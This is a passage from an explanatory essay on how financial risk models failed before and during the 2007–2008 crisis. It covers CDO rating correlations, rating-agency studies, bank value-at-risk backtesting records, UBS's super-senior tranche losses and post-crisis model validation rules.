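| 12.5% | CC | BBB- | Below the scale | B- |

A rise from 5% to 7.5% lowers the bonds themselves by only two grades, from BB+ to BB-. It takes the middle tranche of the second CDO from AAA to the edge of investment grade. At 10% that tranche loses half its expected payoff, while the middle tranche of an original CDO loses 8%. Errors in correlation have a similar effect. When Coval and colleagues doubled their correlation setting, the same AAA tranche fell to B+. (Their setting appears to be on a different scale from ρ above, so the two can't be compared directly.)

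This simulation understated the risk of the second CDO, because it assumed that defaults in one pool were independent of defaults in another. If the pools are instead very large and share the same M, as pools of American mortgages would if house prices fell everywhere, they all have the same default rate, and the second round of pooling adds no safety. Once that rate passes 24%, every middle tranche is worthless, and so is the whole of the second CDO, including its AAA tranche. With p = 5%, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,000 if ρ is 0.1 and 1 in 37 if ρ is 0.3.

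Real pools differed by region and date, so this is an extreme case, but the actual securities came close to it. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined 534 ABS CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, about 70% of the contents were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs, which also held housing debt. About three-quarters of the contents dated from 2005 and 2006.

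### Where the agencies' numbers came from

The rating agencies had separate groups of analysts for mortgage securities and CDOs. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that the CDO analysts took their colleagues' ratings of the mortgage securities as given and adapted the methods they already used for corporate debt. They had very little data on how mortgage securities default together, so they relied mostly on judgement. When S&P introduced its new CDO model in November 2001, it set the correlation between two securities backed by the same kind of loan at 0.3, the figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

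That analogy misrepresented the structure of the risk, as well as giving a doubtful number. A company can fail because of its own bad management, so a good deal of its risk is independent of other companies in its industry. A mortgage security contains so many loans that the luck of individual borrowers mostly averages out, leaving mainly the risk they share. Two such securities should therefore be much more closely correlated than two companies, or than two of the loans inside them.

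The default probabilities came from historical records, but subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, and their record covered one fairly mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices. While prices rise, a borrower in trouble can usually sell or refinance, so defaults are few and seem unrelated.

The formula shows why a larger database from the same years wouldn't have helped much. A million loans provide a million values of Z but share only a few values of M. Suppose that the true default probability is 5%, the true correlation is 0.3, and the economy is in a good state throughout the sample period, with M at 1. Then only 0.4% of the loans default. An analyst who uses the correct correlation but takes 0.4% as the default probability will calculate the chance of losing more than 30% of the loans as about 1 in 30,000, when it is really 1 in 70. Her model will still pass a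 backtest on the same years.

Regional housing slumps could have provided some information about falling prices, but not about whether prices might fall in every region at once. The agencies could have entered a national price fall by hand, as a bank does in a stress test, but they would have had to choose its size and probability themselves.

The loans were also changing. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Coval and colleagues report that over the same decade subprime borrowers took larger loans relative to the value of their houses, more of them had second mortgages, and more provided little or no proof of income. So the default rates of earlier borrowers were a poor guide to those of later borrowers, even before house prices fell.

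The ratings probably contributed to this decline. MacKenzie and Spears write that demand from CDOs for middle tranches displaced the traditional buyers, who had examined the underlying mortgages carefully. The new buyers mainly needed to know whether the pool would get the right rating. Coval and colleagues add that demand for the finished securities lowered borrowing costs and contributed to the housing boom. The timing is consistent with this account, but it doesn't show how much of the decline the ratings caused, since lenders who expected house prices to keep rising would have relaxed their standards anyway.

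### The correlation crisis of May 2005

Two years before the mortgage losses, there was a smaller crisis in CDOs of corporate debt. Investment banks had sold their customers products that imitated the middle tranches of CDOs. This left the banks with more insurance against defaults on middle tranches than they wanted, so they passed some of it on to hedge funds. The hedge funds paid for it by selling insurance on the lowest tranches, which earned them more than they spent. They sized the two positions so that if companies' creditworthiness rose or fell generally, gains on one would offset losses on the other.

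The funds were still exposed to correlation. The lowest tranche does best when there are hardly any defaults, which is much more likely when correlation is high. If correlation fell, those who had insured the lowest tranches would lose money.

On 5 May 2005, S&P cut its ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. The economy was otherwise healthy, so traders saw the downgrades as trouble at particular companies, which hurts the lowest tranche and leaves the middle one almost untouched. People who traded at the time told MacKenzie and Spears that a large hedge fund then began to close its positions. That raised the price of insurance on the lowest tranches and lowered it on the middle ones, so other funds with the same positions lost money and tried to close them too. On some days, the standard copula model could not reproduce the market's prices with any correlation between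 0 and 1.

The trade was crowded, like LTCM's, and its losses showed that a hedge calculated with one correlation can fail when the correlation changes. But it was a limited warning about mortgages, because it involved corporate debt and correlation moved in the opposite direction from the one that would destroy AAA tranches in 2007. Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but there was no spectacular bankruptcy, and traders kept using the same models.

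### What happened to the ratings

Benmelech and Dlugosz used Moody's records of every structured security it rated to count rating changes by year. They compared these with changes in Moody's corporate bond ratings to gauge how much damage an ordinary recession does.

| Year | Downgrades of structured securities | Average size, in grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 874 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 986 | 2.5 |
| 2007 | 8,109 | 4.7 |
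| 2008, to 22 September | 36,880 | 5.6 |

Of the 2008 downgrades, 11,327 were of AAA securities. In 2002, the worst year for corporate bonds in the sample, Moody's downgraded 30% of them, but by an average of only 1.8 grades. Corporate ratings changed often but by small amounts, whereas structured ratings barely moved for years and then collapsed, as you would expect from a pool whose losses depend mainly on M.

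A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion rather than a loss, and agencies under public attack may overcorrect. But the losses were also very large. By early 2009 financial institutions had written down $520 billion, 42% of it on ABS CDOs. Citigroup accounted for $34 billion of the ABS CDO losses, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Write-downs follow market prices, so they include the effects of panic and forced selling as well as expected defaults.

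### Did one formula cause the crisis?

In 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon blamed the Gaussian copula, and in particular David Li, the analyst who had introduced copula functions into CDO modelling. Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who also interviewed LTCM's partners, and his co-author Spears reject this. They drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the people who build models for banks and funds. To avoid hindsight, they relied mainly on eight quants they had interviewed before the crisis. Five of those had given an opinion of the formula. Four disliked it, and the fifth, the most junior, defended it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events. The sample is small, but it includes two people who had made important contributions to the model.

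The quants' main complaint, which anyone could check, was that no single correlation ever explained the prices of all the tranches of a CDO. If the formula were right, one correlation would have been enough, because the tranches share the same pool. Traders always had to use a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones.

They kept using the standard model because the bank's other departments did. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted the bank to count all of the expected profit at once, to raise that year's bonus. The accountants first had to accept an estimate of the deal's value, and the risk managers had to accept that the trader had hedged it. Both groups used the standard model. One quant said a better model would not help him, because everyone else would keep setting prices with the old one. His hedges would appear to be wrong, and he might lose money for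 years before he turned out to be right.

These quants mostly handled CDOs of corporate debt, and their departments' losses were too small to bring down a bank. A billion dollars was a large loss for those departments, but MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it took $20–50 billion to bring down a global bank. Losses of that size came from ABS CDOs, through the rating agencies' ratings. By 2007 the agencies had only partly moved from simpler models related to Li's to full copulas, and MacKenzie and Spears don't think the change mattered much.

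The table of probabilities above supports them. With a default probability of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the same formula gives a 1 in 16 chance that more than 30% of the loans default, and nobody could have sold a tranche with that risk as AAA. A formula with fatter tails would have given some extra protection, but not enough to compensate for default rates estimated in a boom. The Gaussian copula is still flawed, because it treats correlation as constant and cannot represent lenders who change their behaviour because of the ratings.

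Issuers could also download the agencies' software. Several people told MacKenzie and Spears that they or their firms had used or sold programs that searched for the highest-yielding pool that would still get a large AAA tranche. Investors generally demand higher yields on securities they consider risky, so these programs looked for pools that investors considered riskier than the agency did. A model that is reasonably accurate on a random sample of securities may therefore be badly wrong about the ones that issuers bring to the agency. Jorion made a similar point about how LTCM chose its positions.

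### Ratings more generous than the model

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three rating agencies, which they don't name. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's credit model allowed to be rated AAA with the share that actually got the rating. On average, the model allowed 63.4%, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA. The actual share was larger than the model allowed in 84% of cases.

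The extra amount was largest where the model was strictest. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. The agencies said they also considered factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience and any insurance, but these explained very little of the difference. If the analysts had good private information, the CDOs with large additions should have performed at least as well as the others. They performed worse, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year of issue.

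The agency also did not follow its own standard for AAA. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the default limit it had published for AA. This made less difference, equivalent to about 2.7 points of extra AAA.

All this is good evidence that the model alone did not produce the ratings. It is weaker evidence about why the mortgage CDOs failed, as the breakdown by type shows:

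| What the CDO held | Average AAA share | Points above the model | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 79.8% | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63.0% |

The CDOs made of mortgage securities had the smallest additions to the AAA share allowed by the agency's model, and the worst results. The CDOs made of corporate loans had the largest additions and did far better, though Moody's was still reviewing its ratings of those in August 2009. If the additions had been the main problem, CDOs with larger ones should generally have done worse. The model already allowed mortgage CDOs a very large AAA share, presumably because of the default rates and correlations that went into it. Griffin and Tang did not test those inputs.

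### Fees and rating shopping

The issuer of a security chooses and pays the agency that rates it. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products and 32% from corporate bonds, so it had a strong reason to keep issuers happy. But issuers also pay for corporate ratings, which performed much better. Payment by issuers therefore can't fully explain why the structured ratings failed, unless it does more harm when the agency has less evidence and the issuer can redesign the product until it passes.

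Benmelech and Dlugosz tested a specific version of the charge, rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for ratings and uses the most lenient. If this was common, securities with a single rating should have done worse. They examined about 28,000 rated securities in the 534 ABS CDOs to see which ones the agencies had downgraded by January 2008.

The agencies had downgraded 13% of securities with one rating and 22% of those with three. But after Benmelech and Dlugosz adjusted for the type of security and when it was issued, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, and those that only S&P had rated did worst. For AAA securities alone the estimate was 13.8 points, but it was smaller and not statistically significant in another version of the test. Griffin and Tang used different data and found no sign that CDOs with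 several ratings did better.

Some ratings shopping probably happened, but more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings, so it can't account for most of the collapse. S&P and Fitch also gave the same initial rating to 81% of the securities that both had rated. If both agencies had used the same kind of formula and data from the same years of rising prices, a second rating was closer to a repeat of internal validation than to the independent check it appeared to be to buyers. The agencies could also have agreed because they competed for business by matching each other's leniency, and these data can't distinguish the two explanations.

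### What the agencies knew

It would help to know which dangers the agencies overlooked and which they saw and accepted. Some mistakes were plainly accidental. In 2008 Moody's acknowledged that a programming error had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities, which Griffin and Tang identify as constant proportion debt obligations, a highly leveraged product related to the CDO. They also note that S&P admitted to errors in five deals.

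The agencies seem to have missed how much the second round of tranching magnified small errors. Coval and colleagues think regulators and investors missed it too, which counts against the idea that the agencies were simply hiding it. They also point out that a rating covers only how likely a security is to default, not when it is likely to do so. A senior tranche fails in a severe slump, when its owner's other investments are failing too, so it should pay more than a corporate bond with the same rating. A buyer who treated the two as equivalent would have misjudged the tranche even if its AAA rating was correct.

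The danger of a common shock was known before the crisis. The specialists van Deventer and Imai warned in a 2003 book that the usual models ignored the link between defaults and the wider economy. Moody's analysts wrote in 2005 that CDOs were becoming concentrated in mortgage securities, and that this made it more likely that many would default together. They changed their model to allow for this. Arturo Cifuentes, who later testified to the Senate about the agencies, suspected that the new assumptions were more relaxed than the old ones, though he called his calculation inconclusive.

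Fitch's analysts also knew what their model assumed about house prices. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked them about it on a conference call. By the firm's account, the analysts said that the model relied on prices rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year. They said it would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% or 2% for a long time, with possible damage as high up as the AAA tranches. The account, which is only one side's record of the call, also says that the analysts were highly confident in their ratings.

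US securities regulators searched more than two million emails and found a few cynical internal messages from the rating agencies. One analyst complained that her firm's model did not capture half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". So few messages are weak evidence of how most analysts thought, but they do show that some people at the agencies recognized that a rating could go ahead when the model was inadequate.

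Many of the firms that traded in these securities had no correlation model of their own. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a company that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model it had used. MacKenzie got a blank stare, as the company had never had its own.

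## Bank records: value-at-risk forecasts against actual losses

Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) records are better suited to studying how often tested models fail, which cases like LTCM and the mortgage CDOs can't show. A large bank forecasts its VaR every trading day and then records what it made or lost, including on the hundreds of days when nothing much happens.

### How much a year of exceptions can reveal

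Bank supervisors pass a 99% VaR model if it has no more than four exceptions in 250 trading days. Because that limit allows for bad luck, it also lets some bad models through. Suppose that exceptions happen independently, with the same probability p each day. The chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is then

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a model whose true exception rate is 2%, twice the stated rate, the chances are:

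- no exceptions: 0.6%
- one: 3.3%
- two: 8.3%
- three: 14.0%
- four: 17.7%

These add up to 44%, so the model passes almost as often as it fails. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| True exception rate | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of 0–4 (pass) | Chance of 5–9 | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
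| 4% | 10 | 3% | 43% | 54% |

Under a normal distribution, a VaR that is only 12% too low doubles the expected number of exceptions, and one that is 25% too low raises the exception rate to 4%. The test therefore often misses small errors and usually catches large ones, which is reasonable for a rule that can raise a bank's capital requirement.

More data would make the test more reliable. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 14 exceptions would fail an accurate model about 8% of the time and pass a model with a true exception rate of 2% only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank holds different positions in a different market. Nieppola (2009), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, recommends testing at a lower confidence level instead. A 95% VaR should produce 12 or 13 exceptions a year, which gives the test more data. But most of these exceptions are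 ordinary bad days, and a model that predicts them correctly can still be wrong about the worst days.

### Timing and size

Four exceptions in one week count the same as four spread over a year, though the bank has much less time to react to them. A loss 1% above the VaR also counts the same as a loss thirty times the VaR.

One statistical test of the timing of exceptions compares the probability of an exception on the day after another exception with the probability on other days. The two should be equal if the model is accurate. Another test is based on the gaps between exceptions. As Nieppola points out, a good model should react quickly when volatility changes, and a cluster of exceptions suggests that it hasn't.

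*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) shows how this can happen, using the S&P 500. The index's daily volatility averaged only 0.7% from 2004 to 2006. Many banks estimated volatility by weighting all days in a long past window equally, so their forecasts stayed low for months after markets became more volatile in 2007. A weighted average, in which each day counts 6% less than the next, adjusted much faster.

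To see how much difference this makes, suppose that daily volatility doubles overnight from 0.7% to 1.4% and stays there, and that returns follow a normal distribution. The chance that the next day's loss exceeds a 99% VaR is then roughly:

| Trading days since volatility doubled | Three-year average | One-year average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 20 | 11% | 10% | 2% |
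| 60 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 125 | 8% | 3% | 1% |

All three methods have the right formula and are accurate until the change. The slow ones then produce exceptions at many times the stated rate for half a year.

### Five American banks before and during the crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, tested the VaR forecasts of five large American banks. The banks had given their daily 99% VaR and daily trading results to the Federal Reserve, where both researchers are economists. For most of the banks, the data start in the early 2000s, and they run through the financial crisis, which O'Brien and Szerszen date from June 2007. To keep the banks anonymous, they numbered them and rescaled their results to hide the dollar amounts.

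Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. By that measure their models were fine. But nearly all of the exceptions came in the crisis:

| Bank | Exception rate before June 2007 | Exception rate from June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The data for bank 5 start only in 2005. The average was correct because VaR that was too high for years offset VaR that was much too low in a crisis.

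The size of the losses beyond VaR was worse than their frequency. At bank 2, the worst loss exceeded that day's VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR during the crisis. At bank 4, the multiple was 26. A supervisor who only counted exceptions would have recorded each of these losses as a single exception.

The banks' VaR forecasts looked cautious before the crisis partly because of how trading results were reported. VaR covered only changes in the value of the banks' positions, but the reported results also included fees, commissions and interest, which are normally positive. If a bank's positions lost $10 million on a day when it earned $4 million in fees, it compared a $6 million loss with its VaR. To compare the banks' models with simpler ones, O'Brien and Szerszen calculated VaR directly from each bank's past trading results, which include the fees. Much of the apparent caution disappeared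 when they used historical simulation on these results, which gave exception rates between 0.7% and 2.0% before the crisis.

They also tried a GARCH model, a standard way to forecast volatility when it changes over time:

σ²ₜ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ₋₁ + b₂ε²ₜ₋₁

Here σ²ₜ is the forecast variance for day t, εₜ₋₁ is the previous day's surprise (the actual result minus the expected one), and the b's are constants that the modeller estimates, in this case from the previous two years. A large surprise raises the next day's forecast, and the effect then fades. The model contains no information about what the bank owns.

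Before the crisis, the GARCH model's exception rates were between 0.7% and 1.1%, close to the expected 1%. During the crisis they were between 2.4% and 3.4%, with little clustering. Compared with the banks' own models, this was a large improvement at banks 2 and 4 and a small one at banks 1 and 3, but at bank 5 the GARCH model had slightly more exceptions. Slow updating therefore explains most of the clustering, but even the GARCH model, which updated quickly, had two to three times as many exceptions as it should have during the crisis.

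After a single huge loss, the GARCH model forecast far too much volatility for the following days. At banks 3 and 5, the bank's own VaR predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss better than the GARCH model did, probably because the bank knew its current positions. Versions of the model with fatter tails than the normal distribution did somewhat better at three banks and worse at banks 2 and 4.

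The banks' own forecasts changed slowly because they relied on one to five years of past prices, about three on average. Banks also took about a month on average to add new prices. VaR at the five banks rose during the crisis, but over months. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that such a slow rise could have caused the heavy simultaneous selling that some economists attribute to VaR limits.

Berkowitz and O'Brien had found the same pattern in *How accurate are value-at-risk models at commercial banks?* (2002), which examined six large American banks between 1998 and 2000. The banks' forecasts were generally too cautious, but exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted in August 1998, and a simple GARCH model was at least as accurate as the banks' own models. Several later studies of Canadian, European and American banks between 1999 and early 2007 also found that VaR was too high, so the calm-year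 result is probably not limited to five banks. The evidence about turbulent periods is weaker because it comes from only two episodes.

### UBS: nine quiet years and 29 exceptions

The Swiss bank UBS had the most extreme published record. In the third quarter of 2007 it reported 16 exceptions (days when losses exceeded the value-at-risk forecast) at the 99% level, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), an article on the trade site Risk.net. An accurate model would have produced about 0.6 in a quarter. Credit Suisse had seven at the same level. UBS had 13 more in the fourth quarter, for a total of 29 that year.

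UBS's lack of exceptions from the start of 1999 to the middle of 2007 should also have raised questions. An accurate 99% model would have produced about 21 exceptions in that period, and the chance of none is about 1 in 2 billion, so the VaR was far too high for the results UBS compared it with. Fee income may be part of the reason, as it was at the American banks. The supervisors' test can't detect this problem, because it passes any model with no exceptions.

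From 1999 to 2007, UBS had 29 exceptions, where an accurate model would have produced 22 or 23 on average. An accurate model would produce at least 29 by chance about one time in ten. The total alone was therefore not a good reason to reject the model.

### How the mortgage positions dropped out of UBS's risk reports

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgages and related debt between 2007 and the middle of 2008. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, opened an investigation in January 2008 and first required the bank to conduct its own inquiry, which UBS summarized in a report to shareholders that April. The commission's public report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), confirmed the bank's main conclusions. Together, the two reports explain unusually clearly how a bank can hold a very large position that barely appears in its VaR.

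UBS packaged mortgage securities into CDOs and sold most of the tranches, but few investors wanted the safest tranche, called super senior, because it paid so little interest. The bank kept these tranches. It could borrow cheaply enough to make a small profit on them, and the holding was large enough to make that profit worthwhile. By the time the crisis began, it held about $50 billion of them.

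Because the tranches had AAA ratings, the risk system treated them like AAA corporate bonds. Jorion explains that UBS mapped them to those bonds' yield curves, so it estimated their risk from the price history of a different kind of asset. That history did not show how suddenly a super-senior tranche can lose value once losses have used up the tranches below it.

The bank then hedged many of the tranches. In one type of hedge, it bought protection against only the first 2–4% of losses. It then counted the tranche as fully hedged and "VaR neutral", and removed it from senior managers' reports, which showed only net positions. On a $1 billion tranche, the protection covered $20–40 million, and the reports showed no exposure to the rest. UBS wrote down about $21.7 billion on these tranches. Even if it had hedged the entire $50 billion this way, the protection would have covered at most $2 billion.

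In another type of hedge, UBS bought insurance on a tranche from specialist bond insurers. The bank did not take into account that these companies had insured many similar CDOs and so were most likely to fail when UBS needed them to pay.

Several other controls might have caught the problem:

- **Stress tests.** UBS had considered harsher scenarios and discarded them as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management* (2008), another Risk.net article, both the VaR and the stress tests used five years of data from a period of fairly steady growth.
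- **Limits on size.** A simple cap on the face value of the holdings would have worked without any model, but most of the businesses had none. CNNMoney's *How UBS came undone* (2008) quotes the shareholder report's admission that there was no overall limit on the debts UBS was collecting for future CDOs.
- **Approval.** Managers approved the cheaper type of hedge one deal at a time, after the bank already owned the tranches.
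- **Liquidity.** The CDO desk believed that it could sell $50 billion of tranches at short notice if necessary. Another department had put part of the bank's cash reserve into AAA mortgage and consumer debt, which it expected to be able to sell within a month. It couldn't, at least at an acceptable price, and UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on it.

Some people at UBS saw parts of the danger. Internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for an analysis, but it arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's researchers gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they didn't expect losses on AAA securities. CNNMoney reports that in the second quarter of 2007 the CDO desk ignored its own analysis of the market and bought billions of dollars more.

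The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers knew about the risk and hid it, or that they deliberately took incalculable risks for a bonus. The strongest support for this conclusion is that managers were still adding to the position in the second quarter of 2007 and had considered asking for higher limits. The conclusion still calls for some caution, because the commission relied partly on the bank's own inquiry. The commission also admitted that supervisors had missed the danger, which gave it an interest in its repeated claim that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold. In its report, the bank listed the causes without trying to rank their importance.

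In early 2008, UBS took its American mortgage positions out of its daily VaR. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* (2008) reports that the bank did so because it no longer considered VaR an adequate measure of risk for assets that were so hard to sell. The admission was sensible, but removing the positions makes the later exception counts hard to compare with the earlier ones.

### Exceptions since 2020

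American banks still report their exceptions every quarter. Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025) adds up the counts for about three dozen banks from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2024:

| Period | Exceptions per quarter, all banks together |
|---|---|
| Q2 2020 to Q3 2021 | 7 or fewer |
| Q4 2021 to Q1 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Q2 2023 to Q3 2024 | 10 or fewer |
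| Q4 2024 | 15 |

If their 99% models were accurate, the 34 banks would together produce about 21 exceptions in an average quarter. The worst quarter was only moderately above that, with 30 exceptions at 14 banks, and most quarters were far below it. On these numbers the banks' VaR was usually too high, as it was before 2007, although interest rates rose sharply and Russia invaded Ukraine during the period. The article takes the high counts of 2022 as a sign that some models were "found wanting". That may be true of particular banks, and the article names Huntington Bancshares and HSBC North America as repeat cases.

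European banks may have had more trouble. FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reports that the models of banks with large Russian derivatives positions failed to predict the effects of the war in Ukraine, and that these banks faced higher capital requirements as a result.

The American series begins just after the crash of March 2020 and ends before the sell-off over American tariffs in April 2025. It misses the recent episodes most like those in which earlier VaR forecasts failed, so the low counts are weak evidence that the models have improved.

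The counts also don't measure the dollar size of the losses. Huntington's VaR averaged $586,000 in the last quarter of 2024, so a loss that qualifies as an exception there may be trivial for a large bank.

### Was VaR supposed to cover these losses?

Defenders of VaR say that critics expect too much of it. Jorion writes that VaR shouldn't be treated as the worst possible loss, because losses are supposed to exceed it occasionally, and it was never meant to describe how large those losses would be. He also agrees with the economist René Stulz that a large loss doesn't prove that risk management failed, because a bank can measure a risk correctly, decide to take it, and be unlucky.

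This is a good answer to the objection that UBS lost far more than its VaR, but it doesn't explain the number of exceptions, which VaR is supposed to predict. Jorion accepts this and concludes from the 29 exceptions in 2007 that UBS's system was flawed.

A weaker defence is that VaR applies only in normal market conditions. Nieppola calls this both part of the definition and one of the method's main drawbacks. If a bank may exclude days when markets were abnormal, almost no set of exceptions could count against its model. Managers also couldn't use the 1% probability, because nobody knows in the morning whether the day will be normal.

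One remedy is to forecast the size of the losses as well. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR. International rules are due to replace VaR with expected shortfall for setting banks' capital, though several countries have delayed the change. O'Brien and Szerszen tested one version on their five banks and found that, in the crisis, the average loss on exception days was between 20% and 83% larger than the forecast. Expected shortfall is a better quantity to forecast than VaR, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the rarest days in the data.

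Exceptions were also an unreliable warning of which banks were in danger. UBS and Bear Stearns had the most exceptions of the five banks that Jorion compares, and both suffered severe losses. But Lehman Brothers reported only three exceptions at the 95% level in the third quarter of 2007, about as many as an accurate model would produce, and it went bankrupt a year later. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that the crisis showed that exceptions can't predict bank failures. That seems right, since a bank can fail because lenders stop lending to it, or because of loans that its trading VaR doesn't cover.

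### How often the forecasts failed, and why

The records show fairly clearly that large banks' losses exceeded their 99% VaR much less than 1% of the time in calm years, and that during the 2007–2008 crisis the rate at the five banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied was between 2.7% and 10%. They don't show how often crises occur, because hundreds of daily observations from 2007 and 2008 cover only one crisis. A bank that wants to estimate the chance of another within ten years has very few past crises to work from.

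The causes of exceptions are much harder to identify from the numbers. An exception looks the same whether the bank used an old volatility, mapped a CDO to the wrong bond, assumed too low a correlation, or left out a risk. The comparison with GARCH can distinguish slow updating of volatility from the other causes, but it can't distinguish those causes from each other. At UBS, the 29 exceptions showed only that something was wrong, and investigators found the mapping error by reading documents and interviewing staff.

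Daily results also don't show why prices moved. If one bank loses money because house prices fall, and another loses the same amount because rivals are dumping securities it also holds, their records will show identical exceptions. A researcher would need to know who was selling to tell the two apart, and banks don't report that alongside their VaR.

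## Comparisons between firms, and before and after reform

A bank's own records can show that its model failed, but not whether more careful checking would have prevented the losses. Comparing firms that used different methods in the same market, or similar firms before and after a rule change, helps answer that question.

### Eleven firms in the same market

In November 2007, supervisors from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland interviewed senior managers at eleven large banks and securities firms. All eleven competed in the markets that had just collapsed, and some had lost far more than others. The Senior Supervisors Group's report on the interviews, *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), doesn't name the firms, but UBS was probably one, because the highest number of exceptions at any firm in the third quarter of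 2007 was 16, the number UBS reported.

Most of the damage came from super-senior tranches of mortgage CDOs, which some firms had kept in large amounts. The supervisors thought that several habits separated these firms from the others:

| | Firms with smaller losses | Firms with larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| Value of CDO tranches | Analysed the underlying loans themselves | Relied on ratings and kept the tranches at or near face value |
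| Measures of risk | Used several, with different assumptions | Depended on one or a few, often with outdated assumptions |
| Information | Shared it across departments, in some cases from mid-2006 | Left it within departments |
| Funding | Charged departments for commitments that might later need cash | Often charged nothing for them |

The most informative difference between firms was in how they valued their securities. Only a few had their own model for valuing super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007. Those firms saw the danger early enough to consider selling or hedging, and they generally avoided large unexpected write-downs. After trading dried up, some of the better firms made a trading desk sell part of its holding to find out what someone would pay. They also paid attention when a counterparty disputed the value of collateral, because the dispute showed how another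 firm valued similar securities. Unlike internal validation, both checks used information from outside the firm's model.

Using several measures of risk helped for a similar reason. Some firms owned bonds along with insurance against their default, and their systems counted the pair as having no net risk. That was correct only if the prices of the bonds and the insurance kept their usual relationship. A limit on the face value of the bonds does not depend on that relationship, so it would have shown managers how large the position was.

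Several firms that lost money had used the same price history for their VaR and their simpler stress tests, so the stress tests "provided no new information", according to the Senior Supervisors Group. When firms recalculated VaR with data from the crisis, most got a figure 30–80% higher. Another firm had assumed in its stress test that it could cut its positions quickly, which proved unrealistic.

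Timing also mattered, because hedging had become too expensive by the second quarter of 2007. At some firms, managers raised their concerns with senior management in the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to sell or hedge. Some risk managers said that the larger the shock in a stress test, the less plausible their bosses found it, so a firm could run a useful test and still ignore the result.

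### How far to trust the comparison

The supervisors did not control for other differences between firms. They said that their conclusions were judgements drawn mainly from interviews, and that business strategy and appetite for risk also affected the results. A firm that had decided years earlier to stay out of mortgage CDOs would have had small losses however badly it measured risk. Some firms had recognized the risks and accepted them, so better measurement would not have prevented their losses.

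With only eleven firms, some differences will appear by luck. Suppose that five did well and that the supervisors looked at 20 unrelated practices, each followed by five firms chosen at random. The chance that at least four of the five firms following a given practice did well is 31 in 462, or 6.7%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 practices is about 75%. Real practices are related, because a well-run firm probably does many things well, but that makes it harder to tell which of them mattered.

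The interviews also took place after everyone knew how the firms had fared. A manager whose firm has just avoided a disaster will probably remember the earlier discussions as frank and thorough. The findings about communication are therefore weaker than those about valuation. Whether a firm had its own model in early 2007 is a matter of fact, and having one leads fairly directly to selling in time.

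The review stopped at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. The Senior Supervisors Group published its second review, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, in 2009.

Even if the better habits protected individual firms, they might not have protected all eleven at once. A firm that sold its tranches in 2006 needed a buyer. Many firms that hedged used the same few credit indices, and their combined demand moved the price of the hedges away from the price of what they were hedging. The supervisors called this a "crowded hedge". If every firm had seen the danger in 2006, the price of protection would probably have risen sooner, and some firms would still have been too late. But lenders might also have stopped making the worst loans sooner.

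### The rules after 2008

Regulators responded with several changes to how banks test their models and how much capital they hold against the results.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models. It called for independent validation, in which people who had neither built a model nor depended on its results would examine its theory and data, monitor it in use, and compare its output with actual outcomes. These reviewers needed enough authority to make the builders respond. Independent validation addresses bias and carelessness, but not gaps in the price history that builders and reviewers both use.

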